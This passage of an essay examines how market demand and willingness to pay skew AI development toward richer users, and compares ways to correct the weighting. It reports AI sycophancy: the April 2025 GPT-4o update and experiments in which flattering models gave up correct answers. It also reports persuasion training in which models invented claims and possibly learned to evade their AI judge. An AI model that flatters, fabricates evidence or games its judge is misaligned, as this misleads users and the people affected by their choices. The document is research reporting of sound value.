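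The person who uses the assistant also no longer pays for it. A traveller who asks for a cheap hotel wants the best one for her budget, while the advertiser wants her to choose its hotel. Advertisers could bid for influence over an answer's wording through the auctions described in the previous section, but the revenue figures don't show that ads have changed what ChatGPT writes.

Advertising also changes the value of heavy use. Under a flat monthly price, heavy use only adds to the company's costs. With ads, another question is another chance to show one, so the company gains if people keep talking as long as the ad earns more than the answer costs. Whether an assistant's designers act on that incentive is again an inference. (Training on user ratings can produce flattery even without ads.)

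Most AI products don't yet depend on advertising. 赵 reports that only 14% of 44 AI-based web products carried ads, while 84% sold subscriptions. But Meta, whose assistant has the poorest users in Epoch AI's comparison, gets 97.6% of its revenue from ads. Anthropic, whose assistant has the richest users, is not building an advertising network, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. If these differences persist, poorer people may be more likely than richer people to use assistants designed to satisfy advertisers rather than subscribers.

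### Free versions, cheaper plans and competition

Several facts suggest that richer people don't control what assistants do. Most people can use one without paying. Michigan Public (2026) carried an interview with a woman who spends $40 a month on two subscriptions and thinks free AI is good enough for most people, and only about 3% of US households were paying in February. Free users also benefit from much of what paying customers fund, because the free and paid versions usually share much of their training.

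Entry-level paid plans have also become cheaper. Parks Associates notes that Google and OpenAI introduced plans at around $8 a month in early 2026, when the usual price was $20. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic has been lowering prices and adding features to its free version, and argues that the companies are competing to widen their user base. On that view, the income differences in Epoch AI's table are early ones and may shrink.

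Egan and colleagues provide the best evidence on competition. They found that only 20% to 45% of subscribers were still with their provider a year later, depending on the company, and that switching rose when companies released major new models. Using a model of how consumers respond to changes in price and quality, they estimated that consumers are very sensitive to price and have much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI in general. The researchers conclude that companies will have trouble raising prices and that consumers will keep a large share of the benefits.

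Other estimates of retention are higher. a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025* put 12-month retention at 68% for ChatGPT and 57% for Gemini. According to CBS News's *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, the bank PNC found that subscriptions were getting "stickier". These estimates cover different customers and periods, and may differ in how they count people who cancel and come back. If the higher figures are right, the case for strong competition is weaker, though it doesn't rest on retention alone.

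Competition limits how much more richer users count when everyone pays the same price. A lawyer who would pay $100 for a $20 plan brings in the same revenue as a programmer who would pay $21, but the programmer is more likely to leave if a rival offers something slightly better. A company that wants to keep its subscribers therefore has more reason to please the programmer. The lawyer's willingness to pay another $80 gives her no extra influence unless the company finds a way to charge her more.

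This protection reaches only people whom some company wants as customers, so it does little for someone who will never subscribe and has too little money to interest advertisers. Egan and colleagues' conclusion also depends on rival models staying about equally good. If one company's model became much better than the others, that company could charge more and worry less about losing users. Their study leaves out business customers, who supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

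### If people lose their wages

Most people's influence as customers comes from money they earn by working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if AI did most of that work. It argues that economies serve people reasonably well partly because companies need them as workers and customers. If companies stopped needing workers, most people would have less to spend, even in a fast-growing economy. Markets would then respond less to what those people want, even though nobody intended it.

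Under logarithmic utility, willingness to pay for a small improvement is roughly proportional to income. A care worker whose income fell from $50,000 to $5,000 would therefore pay about a tenth as much as before for slightly better medical advice, even if she wanted it just as much. A developer who measured demand by adding up payments would count hers as about nine tenths lower.

Someone would still own the AI systems and receive the income from them. If a small group owned most of them, markets would follow that group's wants, an extreme case of the wealth weighting that already exists. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI systems would make more of the decisions about what to buy and build. Companies could then increasingly trade with each other for purposes that have little to do with what any person wants. Anthropic gets a large share of its revenue from businesses, but this is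 not evidence that such a shift has begun, because most of those businesses still depend on selling to people, directly or through other companies.

How far wages will fall is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that AI had replaced tasks for 27% of employed people who used it at work and created new ones for 21%. Losing a task is very different from losing a job, and the survey didn't measure pay.

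A government could also tax the owners and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on this, because a state that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to its citizens. But their argument depends on who receives the income as well as who does the work. If a government paid everyone an equal and generous share of what AI produced, purchasing power could be more equal than under wages, and adding up payments would favour richer people less than it does now.

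## What demand gets wrong even when everyone counts equally

Suppose everyone had the same amount of money and benefited equally from an extra dollar. Adding up willingness to pay (WTP) would then give nobody extra influence because of wealth. In the earlier example, improvement B would beat improvement A eight to one in dollars, as it does in utility.

Equal incomes alone would not make everyone count equally. Suppose two users each have $50,000 a year, but one has to spend $30,000 of it on care for a disability. Under logarithmic utility, she would pay only 40% as much as the other user for the same small gain. But this problem still arises because a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. The faults that remain when everyone does count equally have other causes, so giving poorer people's dollars more weight would not fix them.

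### Consumers and citizens

In the 1980s, the philosopher Mark Sagoff described asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many said they would go there to ski. Yet nearly all thought the government would be wrong to allow the resort. An analyst looking only at what they would spend would have concluded that they wanted it built.

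Sagoff explained this by saying that people want things for themselves as consumers, but as citizens they judge what their community should do and give reasons for their judgements. These judgements can be mistaken, and the way to find out is to examine the reasons. Someone's willingness to pay shows how strongly she holds her view, not whether she is right. Sagoff called it a category mistake to put a price on such views. It would be like deciding a court case by which side would pay more to win.

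The same problem arises with an AI model's refusal rules. Suppose 1,000 users would each pay $10 for help tracking a former partner, and 1,500 others would each pay $6 to have the model refuse. All of them are equally rich. The developer would collect $10,000 by allowing the tracking and $9,000 by refusing, so it would allow the tracking. But the objectors would pay because they think the tracking is wrong, not for their own pleasure. If they are right, the extra $1,000 from the other side doesn't make the tracking acceptable.

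Economists reply that WTP doesn't have to be selfish. The students could have said what they would pay to keep the valley wild even if they never went there, an amount called existence value. Their moral views would then have counted. Economists can add that a moral judgement rarely settles how much to spend. Someone who thinks the valley deserves protection still has to decide whether to protect it or build a hospital, and asking what she would give up makes her face that choice.

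This second point is strong when a developer is choosing research priorities, but weaker for a refusal rule, which may take few resources to adopt. Including moral views in the total also doesn't answer Sagoff's main objection, since the developer in the tracking example did include them and still decided for the side willing to pay more.

An analyst can also go wrong by counting people's concern for others' benefits but not for their costs. Suppose a feature is worth $10 to Tom and costs him $12, and his sister values each dollar he gains or loses at 50 cents. She would pay $5 for him to have the benefit. An analyst who adds this to Tom's $10 gets $15, which is more than the cost, and approves the feature. But Tom loses $2, which leaves his sister worse off too.

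The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted economists to account for "moral costs", roughly the distress people feel when others do things they consider wrong. *Calabresi's Invite* combines this idea with anthropologists' work on what people mean by value, and argues that scholars should interpret people's values as well as study their behaviour. A developer who did this would ask users why they object to something, not just how much they would pay to stop it.

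### Goods that payment misdescribes

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued more broadly in her 1993 book *Value in Ethics and Economics* that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use a tool, respect a colleague and love a friend, and each of these calls for different behaviour. Markets suit things that people value for their use. A buyer doesn't have to justify wanting such a thing to anyone, and can go elsewhere if she is unhappy with it. Anderson concluded that a price is the wrong way to describe things that people properly value in other ways.

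A good friend will sometimes tell a person that she behaved badly, and the criticism is valuable partly because the friend cares about her. If that person pays $20 a month for a companion app that always takes her side, the payment shows that she likes using it, but not that it gives her what she values in a friend.

Anderson also pointed out that customers show dissatisfaction by leaving, while citizens can argue. If 100 subscribers cancel because an assistant gave politically slanted answers, the company's sales records look the same as if they had cancelled because the app was slow. One letter explaining the problem might be more useful than all 100 cancellations.

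A defender of willingness to pay might answer that people can pay for something without valuing it only as a tool, as when they pay nurses and still respect them. The defender might add that a price is only a way of comparing options, which a developer has to do somehow. This is a fair reply, because a developer can't use Anderson's argument to decide whether to improve medical answers or legal ones. The argument is more useful for identifying questions that a developer shouldn't settle by price, such as whether an assistant should be honest.

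In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), the economist Amartya Sen accepted weighing costs and benefits but called the usual method extraordinarily limited because it values everything by imitating a market. The method therefore "admits only a narrow class of values", and it works only if people don't care about many differences that markets ignore.

Willingness to pay can miss how an assistant gets a result. Suppose two assistants could each persuade a user to stop smoking, one with accurate facts and the other with an invented story about a dying patient. If she never learns the story was false, she might pay the same for either assistant. Someone comparing them could still think the deception matters.

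Sen also noted that what a person would give to protect nature may well depend on what others give, whereas what she pays for toothpaste usually doesn't. Willingness to pay for some AI safeguards depends on others in the same way. A user might pay $20 towards making models refuse to help build weapons if everyone else did too, but nothing if she were the only one, because $20 would achieve nothing by itself. If a survey asks what she would pay without specifying what others will do, she has to guess their contributions.

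Sen preferred a social choice approach, in which people evaluate whole outcomes and a group combines their views using more information than prices contain. This would let a developer consider rights, needs and honesty. But the developer would have to decide how much each one matters, and people who agree to consider all three may still disagree about that.

### People who cannot bid

Giving everyone the same money would still leave out those who can't spend it. Children usually can't buy a subscription, and animals and people not yet born can't buy anything, but AI models can affect all of them. For example, nearly a third of US teenagers say they have talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", according to a survey cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

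Demand can still reflect the interests of those who can't pay, such as children and animals, because other people pay on their behalf. Parents buy things for their children, and many people give money to protect animals or the climate. But the weight of those interests then depends on how much paying customers care about them.

Suppose 1,000 farmers would each pay $5 for a model's advice on saving money by crowding their hens, and 100 other users would each pay $20 to stop the model from giving it. The farmers win by $5,000 to $2,000. If the other users cared three times as much and would each pay $60, they would win by $6,000 to $5,000, although the hens would suffer just as much from crowding as before.

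Parents know their children well, so their payments are usually a better guide to their children's interests than strangers' payments are to the interests of hens. But a parent may want an assistant that keeps a child quiet for an hour, when the child would benefit more from one that ends the conversation after ten minutes.

Replacing prices with votes would still leave out children, future people and animals, because they can't vote either. A developer that wants to count their interests has to work out what those interests are or ask someone to represent them.

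### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

When users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, richer people get no extra influence. Ratings therefore resemble the imagined world of equal wealth, although people who use an assistant more can rate it more often. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that showed how following users' approval can go wrong.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company used several reward signals to score a model's answers during training. An update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

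OpenAI then ran its standard evaluations on the model, and the results looked good. The company also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them too readily.

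Testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25 because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later said this was the wrong decision. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

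The episode is not a clean test of training on ratings, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company thought that several changes might have combined to cause the problem. It believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably made the shift larger. The A/B test is clearer evidence about demand, because whatever caused the flattery, the people who tried the new model responded well enough to persuade the company to release it.

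In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would still mean following what users like, but it would give them time to discover that flattery had misled them. OpenAI also said it would stop future releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good, which would mean overruling demand.

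### Whether people prefer flattery

Cheng and colleagues compared eleven models' answers to requests for personal advice with answers from people. The models approved of what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

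Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI that either approved or disapproved of how they had behaved. Those who got approval rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the approving answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more willing to use the approving AI again for similar questions.

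There was no neutral AI for comparison, so people may have disliked being told they were wrong rather than enjoyed the flattery. They also only said that they would come back, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether they did.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic AI, a challenging AI and a neutral AI that gave several points of view without taking sides. They then chose one to continue with, without being told which was which. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

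If a developer held a vote on which AI style to offer, the sycophantic style would win even with one vote per person, and almost half of the participants would get a style they hadn't chosen. Letting each person pick would solve that problem, but most would still pick the sycophantic style.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI talked with it about personal problems in up to 12 sessions. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who had the neutral AI.

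That difference is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers had also chosen topics in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The average harm to users may therefore be modest, and users do benefit from feeling understood. But the other person in a quarrel doesn't get that benefit, and ratings of an assistant don't include what she loses when the user decides not to apologise.

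Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether more flattery brings more approval. They compared four versions of one model: an objective version told to put accuracy before agreement, an ordinary version with no special instructions, and two versions told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On a benchmark, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. Separately, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one version and rated it from 1 to 5.

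| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect rating, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction rating, compared with the objective version | Exchanges per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 3.57 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 3.38 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 3.41 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 3.28 |

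People rated the objective version lower, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one or talk with them for longer. Demand for flattery may therefore level off, and a company that already has an agreeable assistant may gain little by making it more so. But people also didn't rate the strongly sycophantic version lower, even though it abandoned almost all of its correct answers under pressure. A company that looked only at these ratings would have no reason to avoid it.

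The discussions were about matters of opinion, so participants had little chance to catch the assistant in a factual error. Naveed and Fain also say that people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. If so, a warmer assistant could be just as accurate and lose less approval. In a second study, 198 people each got feedback from one of the four versions on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions.

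The time people spend with an AI is a poor measure of benefit too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined long chatbot conversations, some from users who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The romantic messages may not have caused this, since people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to express such feelings. Either way, training a model to keep people talking could encourage such messages.

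*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 chatbot users over time and found that those who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more engaged with them later. It also links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with people. The link could partly reflect loneliness that users already had, but it is another reason not to treat return visits as proof that a product is good for someone.

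A defender of WTP could say that all these studies measured the wrong thing. A thumbs-up records how a user feels right after reading an answer. If she knew what three weeks of flattery would do, she might pay more for an honest assistant. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value when asked what they expected of AI. The defence is reasonable, but it would require the developer to decide what people need to know before their choices count. That gives up the main attraction of following demand, which is that a developer can use people's choices without judging them.

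### Selling to a simulated crowd

Flattery is only one way to win approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models trained to win customers, votes or attention would also learn to mislead people. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

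GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each person had no money and one vote, which they used to choose between two messages. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had said about the messages.

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misleading or harmful content. The study's summary gives these headline figures:

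| Task | Gain over the untrained model | Harmful content | Relative rise | Share of messages, before and after | Do the gain and the rise come from the same trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 points | Misrepresentation | 14.0% | 2.28% to 2.60% | No, different training methods |
| Elections | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 22.3% | 5.70% to 6.97% | No, different models |
| Elections | 4.9 points | Populist rhetoric | 12.5% | 26.69% to 30.01% | No, different models |
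| Social media | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 188.6% | 1.66% to 4.79% | Yes |
| Social media | 7.5 points | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 16.3% | 1.60% to 1.86% | Yes |

(A gain of 6.3 points means that the audience chose the trained model's message 56.3% of the time.)

The sales result is much weaker than it looks. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before. The 14.0% rise was in the version trained with text feedback, and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the other run.

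The rise in social media disinformation is large for Qwen, and the three checks gave nearly identical results. But for Llama, the same training reduced disinformation from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou described the audience by age, education and income instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average. Disinformation in elections did not rise, and messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

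El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama after training with text feedback and one written before it. In 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. This suggests that simulated customers can stand in for real ones. Nearly all of the descriptions were accurate, so the result doesn't show that people preferred the misleading ones.

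A year later, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a stronger effect in a related experiment. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. One model played the prosecutor and was allowed to use only the evidence on record, while another played a juror. Training rewarded the prosecutor for making the juror more confident that the defendant was guilty. When the juror was hard to persuade, the prosecutor went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six.

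The prosecutor didn't always seem to recognise its own inventions as false. Later versions did worse when Wei and colleagues asked them whether claims they had made up were true. Yet a model trained to spot false claims almost perfectly used misleading or coercive tactics nearly as often. Instructions about acceptable tactics helped at first, but their effect faded as training continued.

Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted points from the reward for each misleading or coercive tactic, which cut the use of such tactics by 55% to 72% in the versions they report in detail. The cuts were largest in models that had first been trained on examples of honest persuasion. The models still became more persuasive than before training, but gained less than without the penalties. The true reduction in misleading and coercive tactics may be smaller, because the same AI judge set the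 penalties and measured the results, so the models may have learned to avoid what that judge could detect.

Honest methods such as logical argument also made the juror more confident, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invented evidence. An audience's approval has the same weakness when people can't tell which claims are false.

### Reputation, repeat purchase and liability

Simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't check it against the sales pitch. A real buyer who orders a phone case because the pitch says it is silicone will notice if it is plastic, and may return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller. El and Zou accept that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims, which might reduce the harm they found.

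Suppose a false claim earns a shop an extra $20 now but costs it $50 in future profit if the customer discovers the lie. Lying then pays only if the chance of discovery is below 40%. The buyer of the phone case will almost certainly find out. Someone whose assistant tells her she was right to stop speaking to her brother may never learn that it was bad advice, because she can't see how things would have gone if she had called him. Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning buyers can't easily judge its quality even after using it.

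The experiments on flattery provide little evidence that experience solves this problem. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic AI kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people who used the neutral AI did, and they felt more and more understood by it. Three weeks may be too short for the consequences of bad advice to appear, but companies often judge a new model even sooner.

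People can recognise flattery when researchers ask them about it. In one experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than other chatbots. When nobody asks, people may not think about it. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the AI that took their side as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People may also notice flattery and enjoy it anyway.

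The GPT-4o episode is the best evidence that reputation can work. OpenAI reversed the update within days, partly because of feedback from users. But the update changed the model suddenly, so users could compare it with the one they had used the week before. The same change would have been harder to notice if it had been spread over a year. Reversing the update also didn't end ordinary sycophancy in OpenAI's models. In the study by Naveed and Fain, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, whereas a model that ignored those opinions would agree about half the time.

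Liability can protect customers who never discover that a seller deceived them, as long as someone else discovers it. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and El and Zou think it could apply to an invented claim about silicone. The penalty has to be large if regulators rarely catch anyone. For example, if a false claim brings in $100,000 and the chance of being caught is one in 20, a company that cares only about profit will stop only if it expects the fine for being caught to be above $2 million.

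Flattery is harder to punish because it doesn't have to include a false statement. A user who fell out with her brother would have to show that the assistant's encouragement, rather than the quarrel itself, caused the break. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy an unregulated kind of harm and think market forces alone are unlikely to correct it. They suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for it before release. Such tests could also protect the brother, who isn't a customer and so can't put pressure on the company by cancelling.

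## Ways to correct the weighting

In the earlier example, a developer who adds up payments chooses improvement A, for which 100 people with $200,000 each would pay a total of $19,990, over improvement B, for which 400 people with $20,000 each would pay a total of $15,984. B would do eight times as much good, so a good correction should lead the developer to choose B. It should still lead to A when A would do more good. Suppose each of the 400 people gained only 0.0001 in utility from B instead of 0.002. They would pay $2 each, or $800 altogether, and B would add 0.04 to total utility while A still added 0.1, so the developer should choose A.

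### Distributional weights

A developer can multiply each person's dollars by a distributional weight, which gets smaller as her income rises:

weight = (reference income / her income)^η

With η at 1 and a reference income of $20,000, a dollar from someone with $20,000 counts in full and a dollar from someone with $200,000 counts as ten cents. A's total falls to $1,999 while B's stays at $15,984, so B wins by eight to one, which matches the ratio of the utilities. In the second version, A wins by $1,999 to $800. The method works this well partly because everyone in the example has logarithmic utility, for which an η of 1 is exactly right.

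The reference income doesn't affect whether A beats B, but it can affect whether either is worth its cost. If each improvement costs $10,000, only B is worth it when the reference is $20,000. With a reference of $200,000, B's total rises to $159,840 and A's returns to $19,990, so both are worth it. It makes sense to use the income of whoever bears the cost, since the developer is comparing the benefits with that person's dollars.

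A single weight per person works less well when the stakes are high. In the earlier example, a woman with $20,000 would pay $19,004 for a medical answer that raised her utility by 3, and a man with $200,000 would pay $19,033 for a convenience that raised his by 0.1. After weighting, her gain appears ten times as large as his, but it is 30 times as large. Bar-Gill instead asks what a person of middling wealth would pay for the same benefit. In a society of two people with $19,000 and $280,000, he multiplies the poorer person's small payments by 7.85 and the largest by 24.64. If they have $50,000 and $170,000, the poorer person's multiplier ranges only from 2.2 to 2.64.

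Bar-Gill notes that a policymaker would need to know how large each benefit is, which is what willingness to pay (WTP) was supposed to measure. Given a formula for utility, the policymaker can often calculate the benefit from the person's wealth and the amount she offers. This fails when she offers everything she can spare, because she would offer the same amount for something even better.

Weights also require income data, which is fairly easy to get in a survey. OpenAI recruited the respondents for its LifeVal benchmark to match the US income distribution, so it could weight their answers without learning anything about its customers. Getting accurate data is harder when users bid over a model they will use themselves, because someone who earns $200,000 but reports $20,000 multiplies her influence by ten. A developer could instead use the typical income of each user's neighbourhood, but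 then a rich person in a poor area would get a poor person's weight.

Weighting by income can go wrong even when the income data is accurate. A user who earns $50,000 and spends $30,000 of it on care for a disability would get the same weight as anyone else who earns $50,000.

### Official practice in Britain and the United States

British officials already have a formula for such weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the current edition of the government's guide to assessing public spending, gives it as

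weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group with twice the median gets about 0.4. If $20,000 were the national median, A's total would fall to about $1,000. Before calculating the weights, analysts adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same money.

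The guide permits weights but does not require them. Analysts who use them must also show the unweighted figures, so decision makers can see the difference the weights make. The Treasury asks for estimates of how a proposal would affect different groups' welfare when redistribution is one of its aims or when its effects on those groups are highly significant. Webster (2026) explains in *The Green Book 2026*, an article for London's city government, that central government departments must follow the guide. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition encourages weighting more strongly than the last one did.

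HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an η of 1.0 when comparing people today with people in the future, who will probably be richer. This is lower than the η the Treasury uses to compare richer and poorer people today, so the same difference in income reduces the value of an extra pound by less. Webster reports that the 2026 edition kept the existing discount rate until an independent review was finished.

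Transport officials are working out how to apply the weights. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for doing so and considers benefits that pass from one market to another. If a faster train service leads landlords to raise rents, some of the tenants' gain goes to the landlords, and that part should get the landlords' weight, not the tenants'. Similarly, if a better AI model helps care workers finish their paperwork sooner, their employers could take the benefit by paying for fewer hours.

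The United States adopted weights in 2023 and has since dropped them. Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, tells them how in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies describe separately who gains and who loses, and add up unweighted dollars.

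Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared that version with a draft that the office proposed in April 2023. The final revision came out in November and began to apply in March 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). The revision let agencies use weights based on the marginal utility of income. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines that option and the data and modelling problems agencies would have to solve to use it.

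In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. Economists have continued to debate the revision. Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, published his review comments in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. He supported a revision, with some caveats.

### Dividing bids by each person's own spread

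A developer who has no income data can rescale each person's bids instead. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the prices vary. This removes differences in income, but it removes some differences in wants too. Consider three people who each price the same three improvements:

| | Accuracy | Speed | Tone | Standard deviation | Bids after dividing |
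|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer with $200,000 | $300 | $200 | $100 | $82 | 3.7, 2.4, 1.2 |
| Student with $20,000 who wants them just as much | $30 | $20 | $10 | $8.20 | 3.7, 2.4, 1.2 |
| Banker with $200,000 who wants them a tenth as much | $30 | $20 | $10 | $8.20 | 3.7, 2.4, 1.2 |

The student and the banker make identical bids, so the method has to treat them the same way. It correctly treats the student like the lawyer, but it also treats the banker like them, which is wrong.

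The theorem that Whitfill and Slocum use to justify the division covers only one person's preferences. When a developer adds up several people's scores, the number used to divide each person's prices determines how much that person counts. The rescaled prices form a single smooth peak, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign that the labellers are comparable. But dividing by the standard deviation gives every labeller the same spread, so the peak could also appear if labellers cared very different amounts.

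In the two-improvement example, rescaling amounts to taking a vote. Each of A's users would pay $199.90 for A and nothing for B, so the standard deviation of her bids is $99.95 and her rescaled bid for A is 2. Each of B's users also has a rescaled bid of 2 for B, whether B is worth $39.96 or $2 to her. So B wins by 800 to 200 in both versions, although it shouldn't win in the second.

Rescaling makes some exaggeration pointless, since someone who doubles all her bids has the same influence as before. But she can still gain by exaggerating one bid relative to the others. Suppose she prices 100 improvements and wants 50 of them, all equally. If she bids honestly, each of those 50 gets a rescaled bid of 2. If she instead bids zero on all but one of them, that one gets about 10.

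The method's advantages over weights are that it doesn't use people's incomes and that any developer that collects several bids from each person could adopt it immediately.

### One person, one vote

A plain vote correctly picks B by 400 to 100 in the first version. It picks B by the same margin in the second, where B does less than half as much good as A, because the ballots don't record how much each voter gains.

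People who hardly care may not bother to vote. If only one in five of B's users voted in the second version, A would win by 100 to 80. But turnout also depends on who has time to vote, so a developer can't rely on it to measure how much people care.

Votes are better suited to questions where strength of feeling arguably shouldn't count. In the earlier case of the rule against tracking former partners, 1,000 people wanted the model to help and 1,500 wanted it to refuse. Total WTP favoured the 1,000, but a vote would have kept the rule. A vote could also have included people who don't use the model, who never appear in a company's sales records. A majority can still be wrong about such a rule, as Sagoff would have pointed out, and voters would need to hear the arguments first.

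The main practical requirement is proof that each voter is one real person. A's 100 users could win with 301 fake accounts, and AI agents make accounts easy to create and run. A company can check identities with phone numbers or official documents, but this disadvantages people who have neither.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed, lets people show how much they care by buying extra votes at a rising price. Casting n votes on a question costs n² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the tenth costs 19, and all ten together cost 100.

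A voter does best by buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to her. Since the price of the next vote rises steadily, someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. If every vote cost the same, anyone who thought the first vote worth buying would want to buy the hundredth too, and the most determined voter could outvote everyone else combined.

But if the credits are real money, the votes measure WTP. Suppose one credit costs one cent, and each vote has a one in a thousand chance of deciding between A and B. A vote is worth about 20 cents to each of A's users and 4 cents to each of B's. A's users buy ten votes each and B's users buy two, so A wins by 1,000 to 800, the same 25% margin as in the plain sum of dollars. Weyl's version divides the money collected equally among the voters, which would leave poorer voters with a little more cash but wouldn't change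 who won.

Now suppose everyone gets 100 free credits that can only be used for voting. If the choice between A and B is the only question, nobody has a reason to save credits, so all 500 people cast ten votes each, and B wins by 4,000 to 1,000 in both versions. The equal credits remove the influence of wealth, but they also remove all information about how much people care.

Votes carry that information again when people can also spend their credits on something else. Suppose the same people also vote on how much the model should remember about them, and that everyone has 0.001 at stake in that question. If a vote is equally likely to decide either question, each person should divide her votes in proportion to her stakes. In the second version, A's users have equal stakes in both questions, so they cast about 7.1 votes on each (fractions allowed). B's users have ten times as much at stake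 in the memory question, so they cast 9.95 votes on that and about one on B. A now wins by 707 to 398.

| Method | First version (B does more good) | Second version (A does more good) |
|---|---|---|
| Total WTP | A, $19,990 to $15,984 | A, $19,990 to $800 |
| Weighted WTP, η = 1 | B, $15,984 to $1,999 | A, $1,999 to $800 |
| Bids divided by own spread | B, 800 to 200 | B, 800 to 200 |
| One person, one vote | B, 400 to 100 | B, 400 to 100 |
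| Quadratic votes, real money | A, 1,000 to 800 | A, 1,000 to 0 |
| Quadratic votes, equal credits, one question | B, 4,000 to 1,000 | B, 4,000 to 1,000 |
| Quadratic votes, equal credits, two questions | B, 3,578 to 707 | A, 707 to 398 |

(In the second version a real-money vote is worth a fifth of a cent to B's users, so they buy none.)

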